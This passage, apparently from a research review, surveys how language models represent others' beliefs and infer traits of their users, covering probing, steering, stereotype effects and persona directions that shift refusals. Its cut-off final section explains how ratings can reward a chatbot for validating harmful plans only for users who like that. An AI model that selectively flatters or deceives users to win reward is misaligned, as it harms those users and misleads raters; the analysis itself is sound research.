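A model could answer the Maxi question without representing his belief, for example by having learned to associate leaving the room with being wrong. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for a representation of the belief itself. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They gave each story to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

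They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true, and others whether Noor would think it true. Probes on many heads could predict the truth. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

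To find out whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues steered it. Pushing the activations towards "Noor thinks this is true" did almost nothing. A direction that combined "Noor thinks this is true" with "this is in fact false" had a large effect, as did the same kind of direction in a second small model, DeepSeek-7B:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Both versions of a story correct |
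|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The last column matters most because a model can get both versions right only if its answer depends on whether Noor saw the swap. Mistral improved a great deal on this measure. DeepSeek hardly changed, so steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek favour the false-belief answer. The directions also transferred to some extent. When the team applied the direction from belief questions to questions about what a character would do next, Mistral's false-belief score rose from 30% to 40%.

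Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to more model families and sizes in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024). According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more accurately. The models' representations of the facts stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, but their representations of other people's beliefs shifted with changes of wording that should have made no difference. Some of the brittleness that Ullman found in models' answers therefore seems to be present already in their activations.

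### How a model looks up a belief

A probe can detect a belief in a network's activations but can't show how the network computed it. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They gave the model simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

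They propose that the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. As it reads, the network tags each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Carla is character 2, the cup is object 2, and coffee is drink 2.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup next to coffee's own tag. This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their tags travel to the last token of the prompt. The network looks back for a place with matching tags, finds it at "coffee", and retrieves the tag "drink 2". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
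4. The network then looks back for the word tagged "drink 2" and retrieves "coffee". This is the *answer lookback*.

Each lookback relies on the attention mechanism. The last token $t$ computes a query vector $q_t$, every earlier token $s$ has a key vector $k_s$, and the weight that $t$ gives to $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. The copy of the tags at the last token shapes the query, and the copy stored at "coffee" shapes the key. When the two match, the product is large and nearly all the attention goes to "coffee". A programmer would recognise this as following a pointer to an address.

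The evidence comes from interchange interventions, in which researchers run the model on two stories and copy activations from one run into the other. In the original story, the answer is coffee. The second story puts Carla and her cup first and uses different drinks, so its answer is tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first. If these activations contained the word itself, the model should say "tea". If they contained only the tag "drink 1", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer".

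Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". "Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, so that output is hard to explain unless the middle layers held a tag that the model had not yet looked up.

Another intervention tested the binding step. The team reversed the order of the two sentences in the second story but kept the same drinks, then swapped in the activations for each drink word. The word "beer" stayed the same but now carried the tags of character 2 and object 2. When the team made the swap in layers 33 to 38, the model answered "beer" to the question about Carla's cup.

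So far nobody in the story has seen anyone else. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model answers "unknown", as its instructions require. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, the network gives this sentence its own tag, and later tokens use the tag to look up what Bob could see. They call this the *visibility lookback*.

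To test it, they copied activations from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't. Copying them at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only copying both together worked, as one would expect if a lookup happens there and needs matching tags at both ends. It is less clear what the lookup retrieves, but the team's best guess is Carla's tag, which would let the model use what Carla knows to answer for Bob.

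These experiments are strong evidence that the model uses a systematic procedure on these stories, but much of that procedure is not specific to reasoning about minds. The binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well for a question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Only the visibility lookback concerns who could know what. The prompt also stated that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. Even with this help, only three of the 15 models tested scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences. The team found signs of the same lookbacks on BigToM, the set of more natural stories that Zhu and colleagues used, but could not repeat every experiment there.

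Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep a belief apart from the facts, using prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched three families of open models for small sets of directions that controlled the answer. One set held the colour but did not mark whether it was a belief or a fact. Directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief had 89 to 95% as much effect on answers about the real cup.

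The distinction between Anna's belief and the real colour appeared in other directions, at the question. Swapping these directions between prompts made the model answer a question about Anna's belief with the real colour, or a question about the real colour with Anna's belief, without bringing in any colour from the other prompt. Steele and colleagues compare the arrangement to a card that holds the value and a switch that controls how it is read. On this account, the network works out what Anna believes from the text when a question requires it, rather than keeping a permanent record.

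### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Researchers distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what someone believes or will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with only the literal kind could correctly say that an opponent expects rock and still play rock.

Older models were already better at identifying a character's false belief than at predicting what the character would do next. On BigToM, an early version of Claude answered 82% of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 28% of the questions about the character's next action. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, scoring 98% and 81%. The action questions test whether a model can predict what a character will do based on a belief, not whether the model itself acts on that belief.

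In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a game against a computer program. The player was an employee who chose in each round whether to work or shirk. The program was an employer that chose whether to inspect, and it adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less.

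These three models earned much more when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice before every move. GPT-4.1 went from 18.5 points per round to 27.8, level with the human players, while DeepSeek went from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini from 14.2 to 22.4. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so only its gain looks like a sign of an ability it had failed to use. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so their gains can't have come from reading the opponent accurately. Those gains may have come from changing moves more often, since the groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

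Sohail and colleagues had their players compete at rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to each program and scored above the human average. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z to keep it from relying on descriptions of the game in its training data.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether a model can plan and act to make someone else believe something. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Two older and smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. Because the tasks also require planning, a failure doesn't show that the model misjudged what the other party believed.

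Van Duijn and colleagues set out three possible explanations for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Models may lack the ability, they may have it but use it only when prompted, or they may represent beliefs in a part of the network that has little influence on their behaviour. The benefit of asking for a prediction favours the second explanation, though the results for DeepSeek and Gemini weaken that evidence. GPT-5's results suggest that the gap has narrowed considerably, whatever its cause.

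A more direct test would be to change a model's representation of another player's belief mid-game and see whether the model's next move changes. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest using the card game Hanabi for this, because players have to reason about what others know without being explicitly questioned about it. They know of no one who has run the experiment.

### How much can text supply?

Children learn about minds by talking, playing and arguing with other people. Language models learn about them mostly from text, which often describes what people think and believe. Van Duijn and colleagues point to *Little Red Riding Hood*, whose plot depends on a girl not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. They suggest that such fiction serves as a large training set for theory of mind.

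The best measurement of what text can teach is Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which covers 41 open-weight models. In one of its stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare how probable each model finds the two possible endings:

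$$\text{log odds}=\log P(\text{garage})-\log P(\text{fridge})$$

This should be positive if David was away and negative if he watched Marta move the wine. The 192 passages varied in whether the character saw the move, how the last sentence was worded, and which place the text mentioned first and most recently.

Whether the character had seen the move reliably changed the log odds in 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. The average model chose the correct ending 56.4% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the best model did so 74.5% of the time. People chose it 82.7% of the time. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points. The models' probabilities could not fully account for people's answers, because people were much more sensitive to what the character had seen.

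The base version of OLMo 2 13B, which had not gone through instruction tuning, was one of the top scorers. So learning to predict text can produce some sensitivity to what other people know before a model receives any feedback. This fits the idea that feedback mostly changes how a network uses what it has already learned about people.

The limit of what models can learn from text alone is less clear. The largest models in the main sample had 32 billion parameters, and a few models of around 70 billion scored at most 73.4%. GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly, but on a different task, and its training also included reinforcement learning. Its advantage could come from more text, the reinforcement learning, or having time to reason before it answers.

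### Shortcuts and transparent bags

Sceptics argue that models recognise the format of a false-belief test and produce the answer that usually goes with it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind when they gave 17 open models the same 192 passages. Larger models did better on the false-belief versions but worse on the true-belief ones, and the wording of the last sentence explained much of this. "David thinks the wine is in the" pushed models towards the old location, and "David goes to get the wine from the" pushed them towards the new one, whatever David had seen.

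English usage partly supports this habit, because people say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether Bo went or know that he didn't. Otherwise they would normally say "knows". A model that learns to associate "thinks" with being wrong will therefore appear to understand false beliefs, but will make mistakes when the character is right. Kouwenhoven and colleagues traced the pattern to pretraining in OLMo 2 and reproduced it by steering along a "think" direction. Instruction tuning weakened it, and further training for reasoning strengthened it.

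Models with this bias may still track beliefs, since people have it too. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also drew human readers towards the old location, about as much as it drew models in the middle of their range. But because of the bias, a high score on false-belief questions alone is weak evidence of belief tracking.

Better tests can rule out the simplest shortcuts. Steele and colleagues gave models scenarios in which a character sees one person paint a cup but doesn't see another person paint it, and varied who painted last. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy depended heavily on the order, so it was partly repeating the most recent colour. Three models with about 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order.

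The main reply to Ullman is that his alterations also test physical reasoning. Pi and colleagues examined models' errors on his modified stories and concluded that many were about the physical scene. To get the transparent bag right, a model has to infer that a person can see the popcorn through it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared once Pi and colleagues spelled out such implications. On this view, the models could reason about beliefs but had a poor grasp of the physical details in the stories.

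The reply is partly convincing. It explains why a model would fail on the transparent bag and still pass many ordinary stories, and it fits the finding in OmniToM that models had trouble working out who has access to which information. But telling the model that the woman can see the popcorn nearly gives it the answer, so passing this version requires less understanding of minds than passing the original. In practice, inferring what someone can see is also a large part of inferring what they believe, so a model that can't do it will misjudge people even if the rest of its reasoning about beliefs is sound.

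### From a character to a user

Like Maxi, the novice who thinks the median function works has a false belief, and a model that detects the missing sort has information the novice lacks. But the evidence so far is mostly about characters in stories, and the situation differs in several ways when the user is the one with the false belief.

In a story like Maxi's, the model can read who was in the room. The novice doesn't mention having tested only sorted lists, and may not know that this matters, so the model has to infer the novice's belief from the code and the way the novice asks about it. The user's beliefs also change in response to what the model writes. A confident "yes" would reinforce the novice's mistake, whereas the model's answer about Maxi doesn't affect where he looks.

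The biggest difference may be that nobody asks the model what the user believes. "Does this return the median?" is a question about the code. If Steele and colleagues are right that a network distinguishes belief from fact only when a question calls for it, the network might process only the facts about the code and not the novice's belief. The model could then correctly say that the function is broken without explaining why it had seemed to work. Or the network might represent the novice's belief anyway, because it learned to do so in pretraining. Stories about Maxi can't show which of these happens, so researchers would have to examine the activations while the model talks to a user.

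## The user model: what a language model infers about the person it talks to

Several teams have examined a language model's activations while it talks to a user. Most looked for traits such as gender, age and nationality, which are easier to verify than whether a novice knows that a median requires a sorted list. Chat models readily infer such traits, often from stereotypes, and some of their answers change when researchers alter the representation of a trait. Researchers have had more difficulty showing that a probe detects the model's own inference, because the activations also encode the user's words, which may reveal the trait by themselves.

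### The dashboard study

In 2023, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg argued that people should have a dashboard that shows what a chatbot assumes about them. They worked with Yida Chen and others on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which much of the later work builds on. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, generating 2,900 to 4,500 conversations for each trait. They then trained linear probes to predict the trait from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B.

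One set of probes, for reading, worked on the activations after an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is". These probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. A second set, for control, worked on the activations at the end of the user's own message and scored 91 to 96%. To steer the model, the team multiplied a control probe's weights for the desired group, $w_{\text{target}}$, by a strength $N$ and added the result to the activations in several layers:

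$$h\leftarrow h+N\,w_{\text{target}}$$

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, cite the study as evidence that chatbots give longer, more detailed answers to users they infer are men than to users they infer are women.

Accuracies above 90% are weaker evidence of a user model than they seem, because a much simpler program gets nearly the same scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the released conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters, with no access to a language model.

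| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Word counts alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg proposes placing a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple features of the text already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole text:

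$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

With a ceiling of 1, the reading probe for gender has $U = (0.94-0.92)/(1-0.92)$, which means it closes about a quarter of the gap between the word counts and the ceiling. The reading probe for education has a negative $U$. The floor and ceiling are so close here that one or two points of accuracy change $U$ a great deal, which is why Garg relies on the raw comparison.

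Probes on other subjects have passed this kind of test easily. Probes for truth that were trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 97% on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while word counts scored 49%. The dashboard data is harder to test this way because a language model wrote each conversation to display a trait, so the text is full of clues to that trait. Some of the clues are quirks of the model that played the user. A word classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations dropped to between 76% and 90% on Llama-2-Chat's.

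Garg concludes that we can't tell from the published accuracies whether the language model has a user model. This conclusion doesn't apply to the steering results, because word counts are irrelevant to whether altering the model's activations changes its answer.

Probes do worse on harder data. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports on probes trained on Gemma and Llama models with two sets of conversations, including the Community Alignment Dataset. In some later layers the probes did better than guessing, but their best F1 scores, averaged over demographic groups, were only about 40 out of 100, or about 70 when the groups were equal in size.

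### Consistency and control

The dashboard probes learned from the trait each simulated user was supposed to have. But a language model can be wrong about its user, and a good readout of its user model should then reproduce the mistake. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for inspecting AI systems, base their definition on this point in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*.

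Let $x$ be a conversation, $h$ the activations it produces, and $\hat A(h)$ the trait that some decoder reads from them. Let $A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$ be the trait that the model's later answers take for granted, which Choi and colleagues call its *revealed belief*. They ask for two things:

$$\text{consistency:}\quad \hat A(h)=A_{\text{revealed}}(x)$$

$$\text{control:}\quad A_{\text{revealed}}(x;\,h\mapsto h')=a'$$

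In the second line, $h'$ is the activations after the researcher has edited them so that the decoder outputs a different trait, $a'$. If the edit changes the decoded trait from female to male, the model's advice on what to wear to a wedding should change too. A decoder's score on each test is how often its equation holds, and neither equation includes the user's actual gender.

To find a revealed belief, the researchers add a question whose answer depends on the trait. Asked where to renew a driver's licence, a model that names an office in Tokyo has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They collect several answers and have GPT-4.1-mini judge, by multiple choice, which value of the trait each answer assumes. "None of the above" is always an option, and the order of the options varies. Averaging over $N$ answers and $m$ orderings gives a probability for each value $a$:

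$$p(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P_{\text{judge}}(a\mid\text{answer }i,\text{ ordering }j)$$

A model also has defaults, such as assuming that users live in the United States. The team therefore compares $p(a)$ with what the model assumes when it has no information about the user. Suppose the novice with the median function asks what to read next, and nine in ten answers recommend a beginner's book. That would be weak evidence that the model inferred the user is a novice if eight in ten answers to a stranger's identical question also recommended one.

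Each training example paired a system prompt that revealed something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, with a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day. The pairs covered 80 kinds of trait. The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model's answer took the trait into account, which left 78,964 for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for Llama-3.1-70B.

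The decoder is a language model that starts as a copy of the model it will read. It follows a method from *LatentQA*, which trains one network to answer questions in plain English about the activations of another. The decoder receives a row of dummy tokens, whose activations the researchers have replaced with those of the model being read, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training makes the right answer more likely. The activations come only from the user's question about calories, not from the system prompt that mentions exercise, so the decoder can succeed only if the model being read has carried the trait forward to the question, where it could affect the answer.

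The most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had described themselves in a survey. On the smaller Llama, the decoder's answer matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, against 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. So when the user's gender and the model's assumption differed, the decoder's answer matched the assumption more often, as a readout of a user model should. A linear probe trained on the users' real genders was worse at predicting the revealed belief, which suggests that the usual practice of training probes on true labels may be a poor way to measure what a model believes about its user.

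None of these figures is high for a trait with two common values, and five points is a modest advantage over asking. A score of 73% is also less impressive if the revealed beliefs were mostly the same. If the model assumed the user was a man in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%.

Asking worked much worse on the larger Llama. Its decoder got 47% of the PRISM users' genders right, while asking the model got 26% or 6%, depending on the form of the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

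### When the readout moves and the model doesn't

To test whether they could use the decoder to control the model, the team picked a target, such as changing a user's country from Switzerland to Lebanon. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to answer "Lebanon", and put the edited activations back into the model. When the decoder read every layer, the model's own answers usually changed to the target too. When the decoder read only layer 15, its answer changed just as readily but the model's answers changed much less, which means the edits had misled the decoder.

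A decoder can therefore pass the first test and fail the second. The team also trained a decoder on the more general data from the original LatentQA work. It was almost perfect at reading users' descriptions of themselves, better than the decoders trained specifically on user traits, but it was worse than those decoders at control.

In the next experiment, Choi and colleagues changed the model without using the decoder. They used a method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that traces an output back to the neurons that contributed to it, and found 14 neurons that pushed the model towards France, 26 towards India and 8 towards South Korea. In one conversation, a user says they can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about themselves. Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to fill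 in "France" as the country. The decoder's readout followed the model's answer fairly closely, although its training had included no such interventions, and this time the single-layer decoder did as well as the other.

This is the best evidence so far that a readout and a model's behaviour can depend on the same thing inside the network. But an infobox has a line for the country, so the model has to name one, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes its infobox requests as relatively contrived. The neurons evidently control what the model guesses when it has to guess. It is still unclear whether they also affect its advice on, say, calories.

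Choi and colleagues accept that passing both tests doesn't identify a single true representation, and they doubt that one has to exist. They argue that for most purposes it is enough to predict what the model will do, including after an intervention.

### Names, jobs and sports

People seldom tell a chatbot their gender or income, but they do mention their work. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested how such remarks affect the activations of four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States.

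They trained their probes on 2,500 messages that stated the traits outright, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The neighbour is included so that the probes learn to distinguish the user's traits from those of other people in the text. For gender, race and class, the probes had an AUC above 0.98 on the three larger models and above 0.92 on OLMo. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

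The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation. On Magistral, the probes distinguished common men's first names from women's with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. Across 50 occupations, the probes' gender readings correlated with the actual share of women in the job, at 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. Inferred class correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

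They also compared GPT-OSS with an older survey in which 398 Americans rated foods, sports, vehicles and other items for their associations with gender, race and class. The probes put about 80% of item pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68% for class.

These results partly answer Garg's objection. A classifier that counted words in "I'm a woman" would have learned almost nothing about nannies or people called Connor, so the link between stated gender and clues such as jobs and names must come from the language model. It is less certain that this link concerns the user, because the word "nanny" may activate the "female" direction no matter who the nanny is. Comparing "I work as a nanny" with "my neighbor works as a nanny" would show whether the probe still separates the user from the neighbor when the clue is a stereotype.

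Steering worked on all three traits. As the researchers steered a model more strongly along the race direction, its guess about where the user's parents came from moved from Nigeria to France, and steering the opposite way reversed the change. The gender direction changed whether the model guessed that the user was called Luna or Max, and the class direction changed whether it placed them in the South Bronx or Manhattan. Like the infobox, these questions test the model's guess about the trait itself.

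Career advice is closer to what users want. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-5 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and asked it to choose between them for a user. The system prompt included a note that mentioned the user's sport, like the notes that chatbots store between conversations. When the sport was one that the probes associated with men, GPT-5 chose the male job 82.7% of the time. The figure for women's sports is 62.5%, but the paper is ambiguous about what it measures. The main text presents it as the share of male jobs, which would be a difference of 20 points. The chart's caption suggests that it is the share of stereotypical choices, which here means female jobs. GPT-5 would then have chosen the male job 37.5% of the time, a difference of about 45 points. The sport affected the advice under either reading.

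When users instead asked what they should do "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to answer and asked for more context over 98% of the time. It would have scored almost perfectly on a bias test in which users state their gender.

The career result doesn't show that a representation of gender caused the difference, since nobody outside OpenAI can probe or steer GPT-5. A user's sport could also affect the choice of job for reasons other than gender, such as a liking for physical work. That explanation works less well for names. Given only a first name, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba about twice as often to users with women's names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with men's names.

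Some personalisation of this sort is useful, and Choi and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for identifying it, which is whether a fully informed user would endorse it. A user who lives in Japan would be glad to get the address of an office in Tokyo, but one who plays netball would probably object to being told less about engineering because they play netball.

### When the user has already said otherwise

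If a user says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, a model should still take him to be a man, because the question doesn't contradict him. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B keep relying on such explicit statements.

The researchers wrote the users' side of 14,000 conversations from templates, so they knew exactly what each user had revealed. Each user began with an introduction that either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or revealed none of these. The user then asked six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or personality. The questions mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items that research links to a stereotype, such as beer for men and going to the mall for teenagers. The study covered 13 demographic groups.

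The team trained its probes only on the introductions, which contained no stereotypes, and included an extra class for "no information". This avoids a weakness of the dashboard data, in which the simulated users conveyed their traits largely through stereotypes. The researchers also measured *surprisal*, $-\log P(g)$, for each group $g$ after the words "I think the race of this user is" or the equivalent. The group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model would be most likely to name. They also asked direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect ones that a model could answer better with that information.

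When users had not stated a trait, stereotypes greatly changed the probes' predictions. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect questions sometimes revealed the inference. Asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

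Stating a trait helped the models identify it, but did not always override stereotypes. For several kinds of user, including those who introduced themselves as white or non-binary, the probe on Gemma chose the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated one in only 24 to 39%. Llama was less affected, though its probe still gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The share of Gemma's answers to indirect questions that named the stereotyped gender also rose, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the pair of genders.

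Forgetting explains part of this, since OLMo's probe accuracy for age fell to 67% by the end of conversations that contained no stereotypes. Llama's accuracy stayed above 90% for every trait, so its errors about gender seem to come from the stereotypes.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered the models back toward the group the user had stated by adding the probe's weights for that group. By the end of the conversation, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases for every group, and in all cases for many of them. When the steering was too strong, the model produced only the name of the group.

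Steering towards "no information" failed for users who had stated nothing. The models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. Perhaps the probe had learned to detect an introduction without personal details rather than an absence of assumptions. If so, replacing an assumption about a user is easier than removing it.

### Leading questions and idle information

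A question meant to elicit a model's belief about its user can itself bias the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was nearly always a woman, whoever the user was. A researcher who relied on that request would conclude that Llama takes everyone for a woman. The team found only two requests that worked for gender on the smaller Llama, the infobox and an obituary. They found no request free of heavy bias for gender on the larger Llama, or for age, region, employment and marital status, so they had to score those against the users' survey answers.

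The sentence "I think the race of this user is" has a similar problem. It makes the network produce a race, even if the network didn't represent the user's race while recommending soup. Such a representation could plausibly be missing earlier if a network works out what someone believes when a question requires it, as Steele and colleagues found for beliefs about painted cups. Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations, which also suggests that some readings carry little information about the user.

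Getting the same answer many times doesn't rule out a default answer either. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how language models infer demographics from a user's question, found that response rates barely changed between runs or with the randomness of sampling. It attributes the inferences to the models' priors, and a strong prior would produce the same stable answers for users who have nothing in common.

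Readings of a model's activations are more reliable when they are taken before anyone mentions the trait, because a leading question can't have produced the result. The dashboard study's control probes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes and Choi and colleagues' decoder all do this, using activations from the conversation itself.

A model may encode information about its user that it doesn't use. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small Llama model that encoded the user's age group but did poorly when asked to state it or to output a random string matching it. Steering the model towards the correct age group improved its performance on both tasks, and steering it away made both worse. So the information was present before steering but had too little influence on the model's output.

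This result also makes the control test harder to interpret. A large enough push along a direction can make a network use information that would otherwise not affect its output, so successful steering shows only that the direction can affect the output. To test whether it normally does, a researcher could take an ordinary conversation, where the inferred trait is present at its natural strength, remove the trait from the activations, and check whether the advice changes. In the novice's case, the researcher would erase "beginner" and check whether the model still explained the missing sort in the same way.

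### Whom a model refuses

A model might infer more than demographic traits. The novice's skill and hopes matter more than age to the answer about the median function. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides a user's persona into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories.

It found that a single direction running from one sort of user to another doesn't capture these personas. They occupy low-dimensional subspaces, meaning small sets of directions. If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in such a subspace, the activations $h$ have a coordinate along each:

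$$c_i=v_i^\top h$$

A network that describes users with several coordinates, instead of a single one running from harmless to suspicious, can distinguish an expert with good intentions from a frustrated beginner and treat them differently for different reasons.

These coordinates predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt, and interventions along the directions shifted the profile the model inferred. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the first result is a form of consistency and the second shows that the profile can be changed. Together they make it likely that changing the profile would change refusals. Confirming this would require an experiment in which the researcher edits the persona, keeps the request the same, and finds that a refusal turns into an answer or the reverse.

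The user model matters more when a chatbot remembers its users, because stored notes could change its answers without the users knowing. For example, the chatbot might fully answer a question about how malware avoids detection for someone whose notes mention a job in security, but refuse to answer it for someone who complained about a former employer last week.

### When does the user model form?

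Chen, Choi, Neplenbroek and their colleagues all experimented on fully trained chat models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the user model. The best clue comes from OLMo, whose developers publish its training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 10 billion tokens of that text, drew about a thousand snippets for each job and sport on a list, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person in each snippet. The share of women in the snippets for a job or sport correlated with the gender that OLMo's activations implied for a user who mentioned it (0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports).

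One would expect that if the associations came from pretraining, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that it is only a correlation. The text also resembles the actual workforce, and the assumptions of the people who write example answers and rate outputs presumably do too. To establish the cause, someone would have to change the text, for example by training a small model on a corpus with the genders of nurses and plumbers swapped.

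Choi and colleagues emphasise the later stages of training, arguing that training on human ratings naturally leads a model to represent its users because answers tailored to the person score higher. The two accounts are compatible if ratings mainly train the model to use what it has already learned from text. Supervised examples can also contribute, as the faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data suggest.

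Post-training has probably had its clearest effect on whether models state their inferences about users. GPT-5 declines to give career advice to someone "as a woman", and the chat models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study almost never answered a direct question with a stereotype, even though their internal representations shifted freely. Base models, which lack post-training, don't have this habit of declining. This suggests that developers have taught models not to state inferences that they still make, although confirming it would require comparing the base and chat versions of one model.

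Such a comparison is awkward to set up because a base model has no user. It predicts both sides of a transcript and may continue the novice's question with another question instead of an answer. The infobox avoids this problem because a base model can complete a half-finished infobox as easily as a chat model can. A researcher could train a probe on the base version of OLMo 2, apply it unchanged to the chat version, and steer both models along the same direction to see whether the representation has more influence after feedback.

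## How reward can teach a model to exploit users and mislead raters

Training on feedback can lead a chat model to act on what it has inferred about its user, because different people score the same answer differently.

Suppose a chatbot learns from its users' ratings, and users sometimes describe a harmful plan, such as gambling with their rent money. Two per cent of them reward the chatbot with +1 if it validates the plan, and the other 98% punish validation with −1. An honest answer earns 0 from everyone. The average scores are:

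- validating everyone: $0.02\times 1+0.98\times(-1)=-0.96$
- answering everyone honestly: $0$
- validating only the 2%: $0.02\times 1=+0.02$
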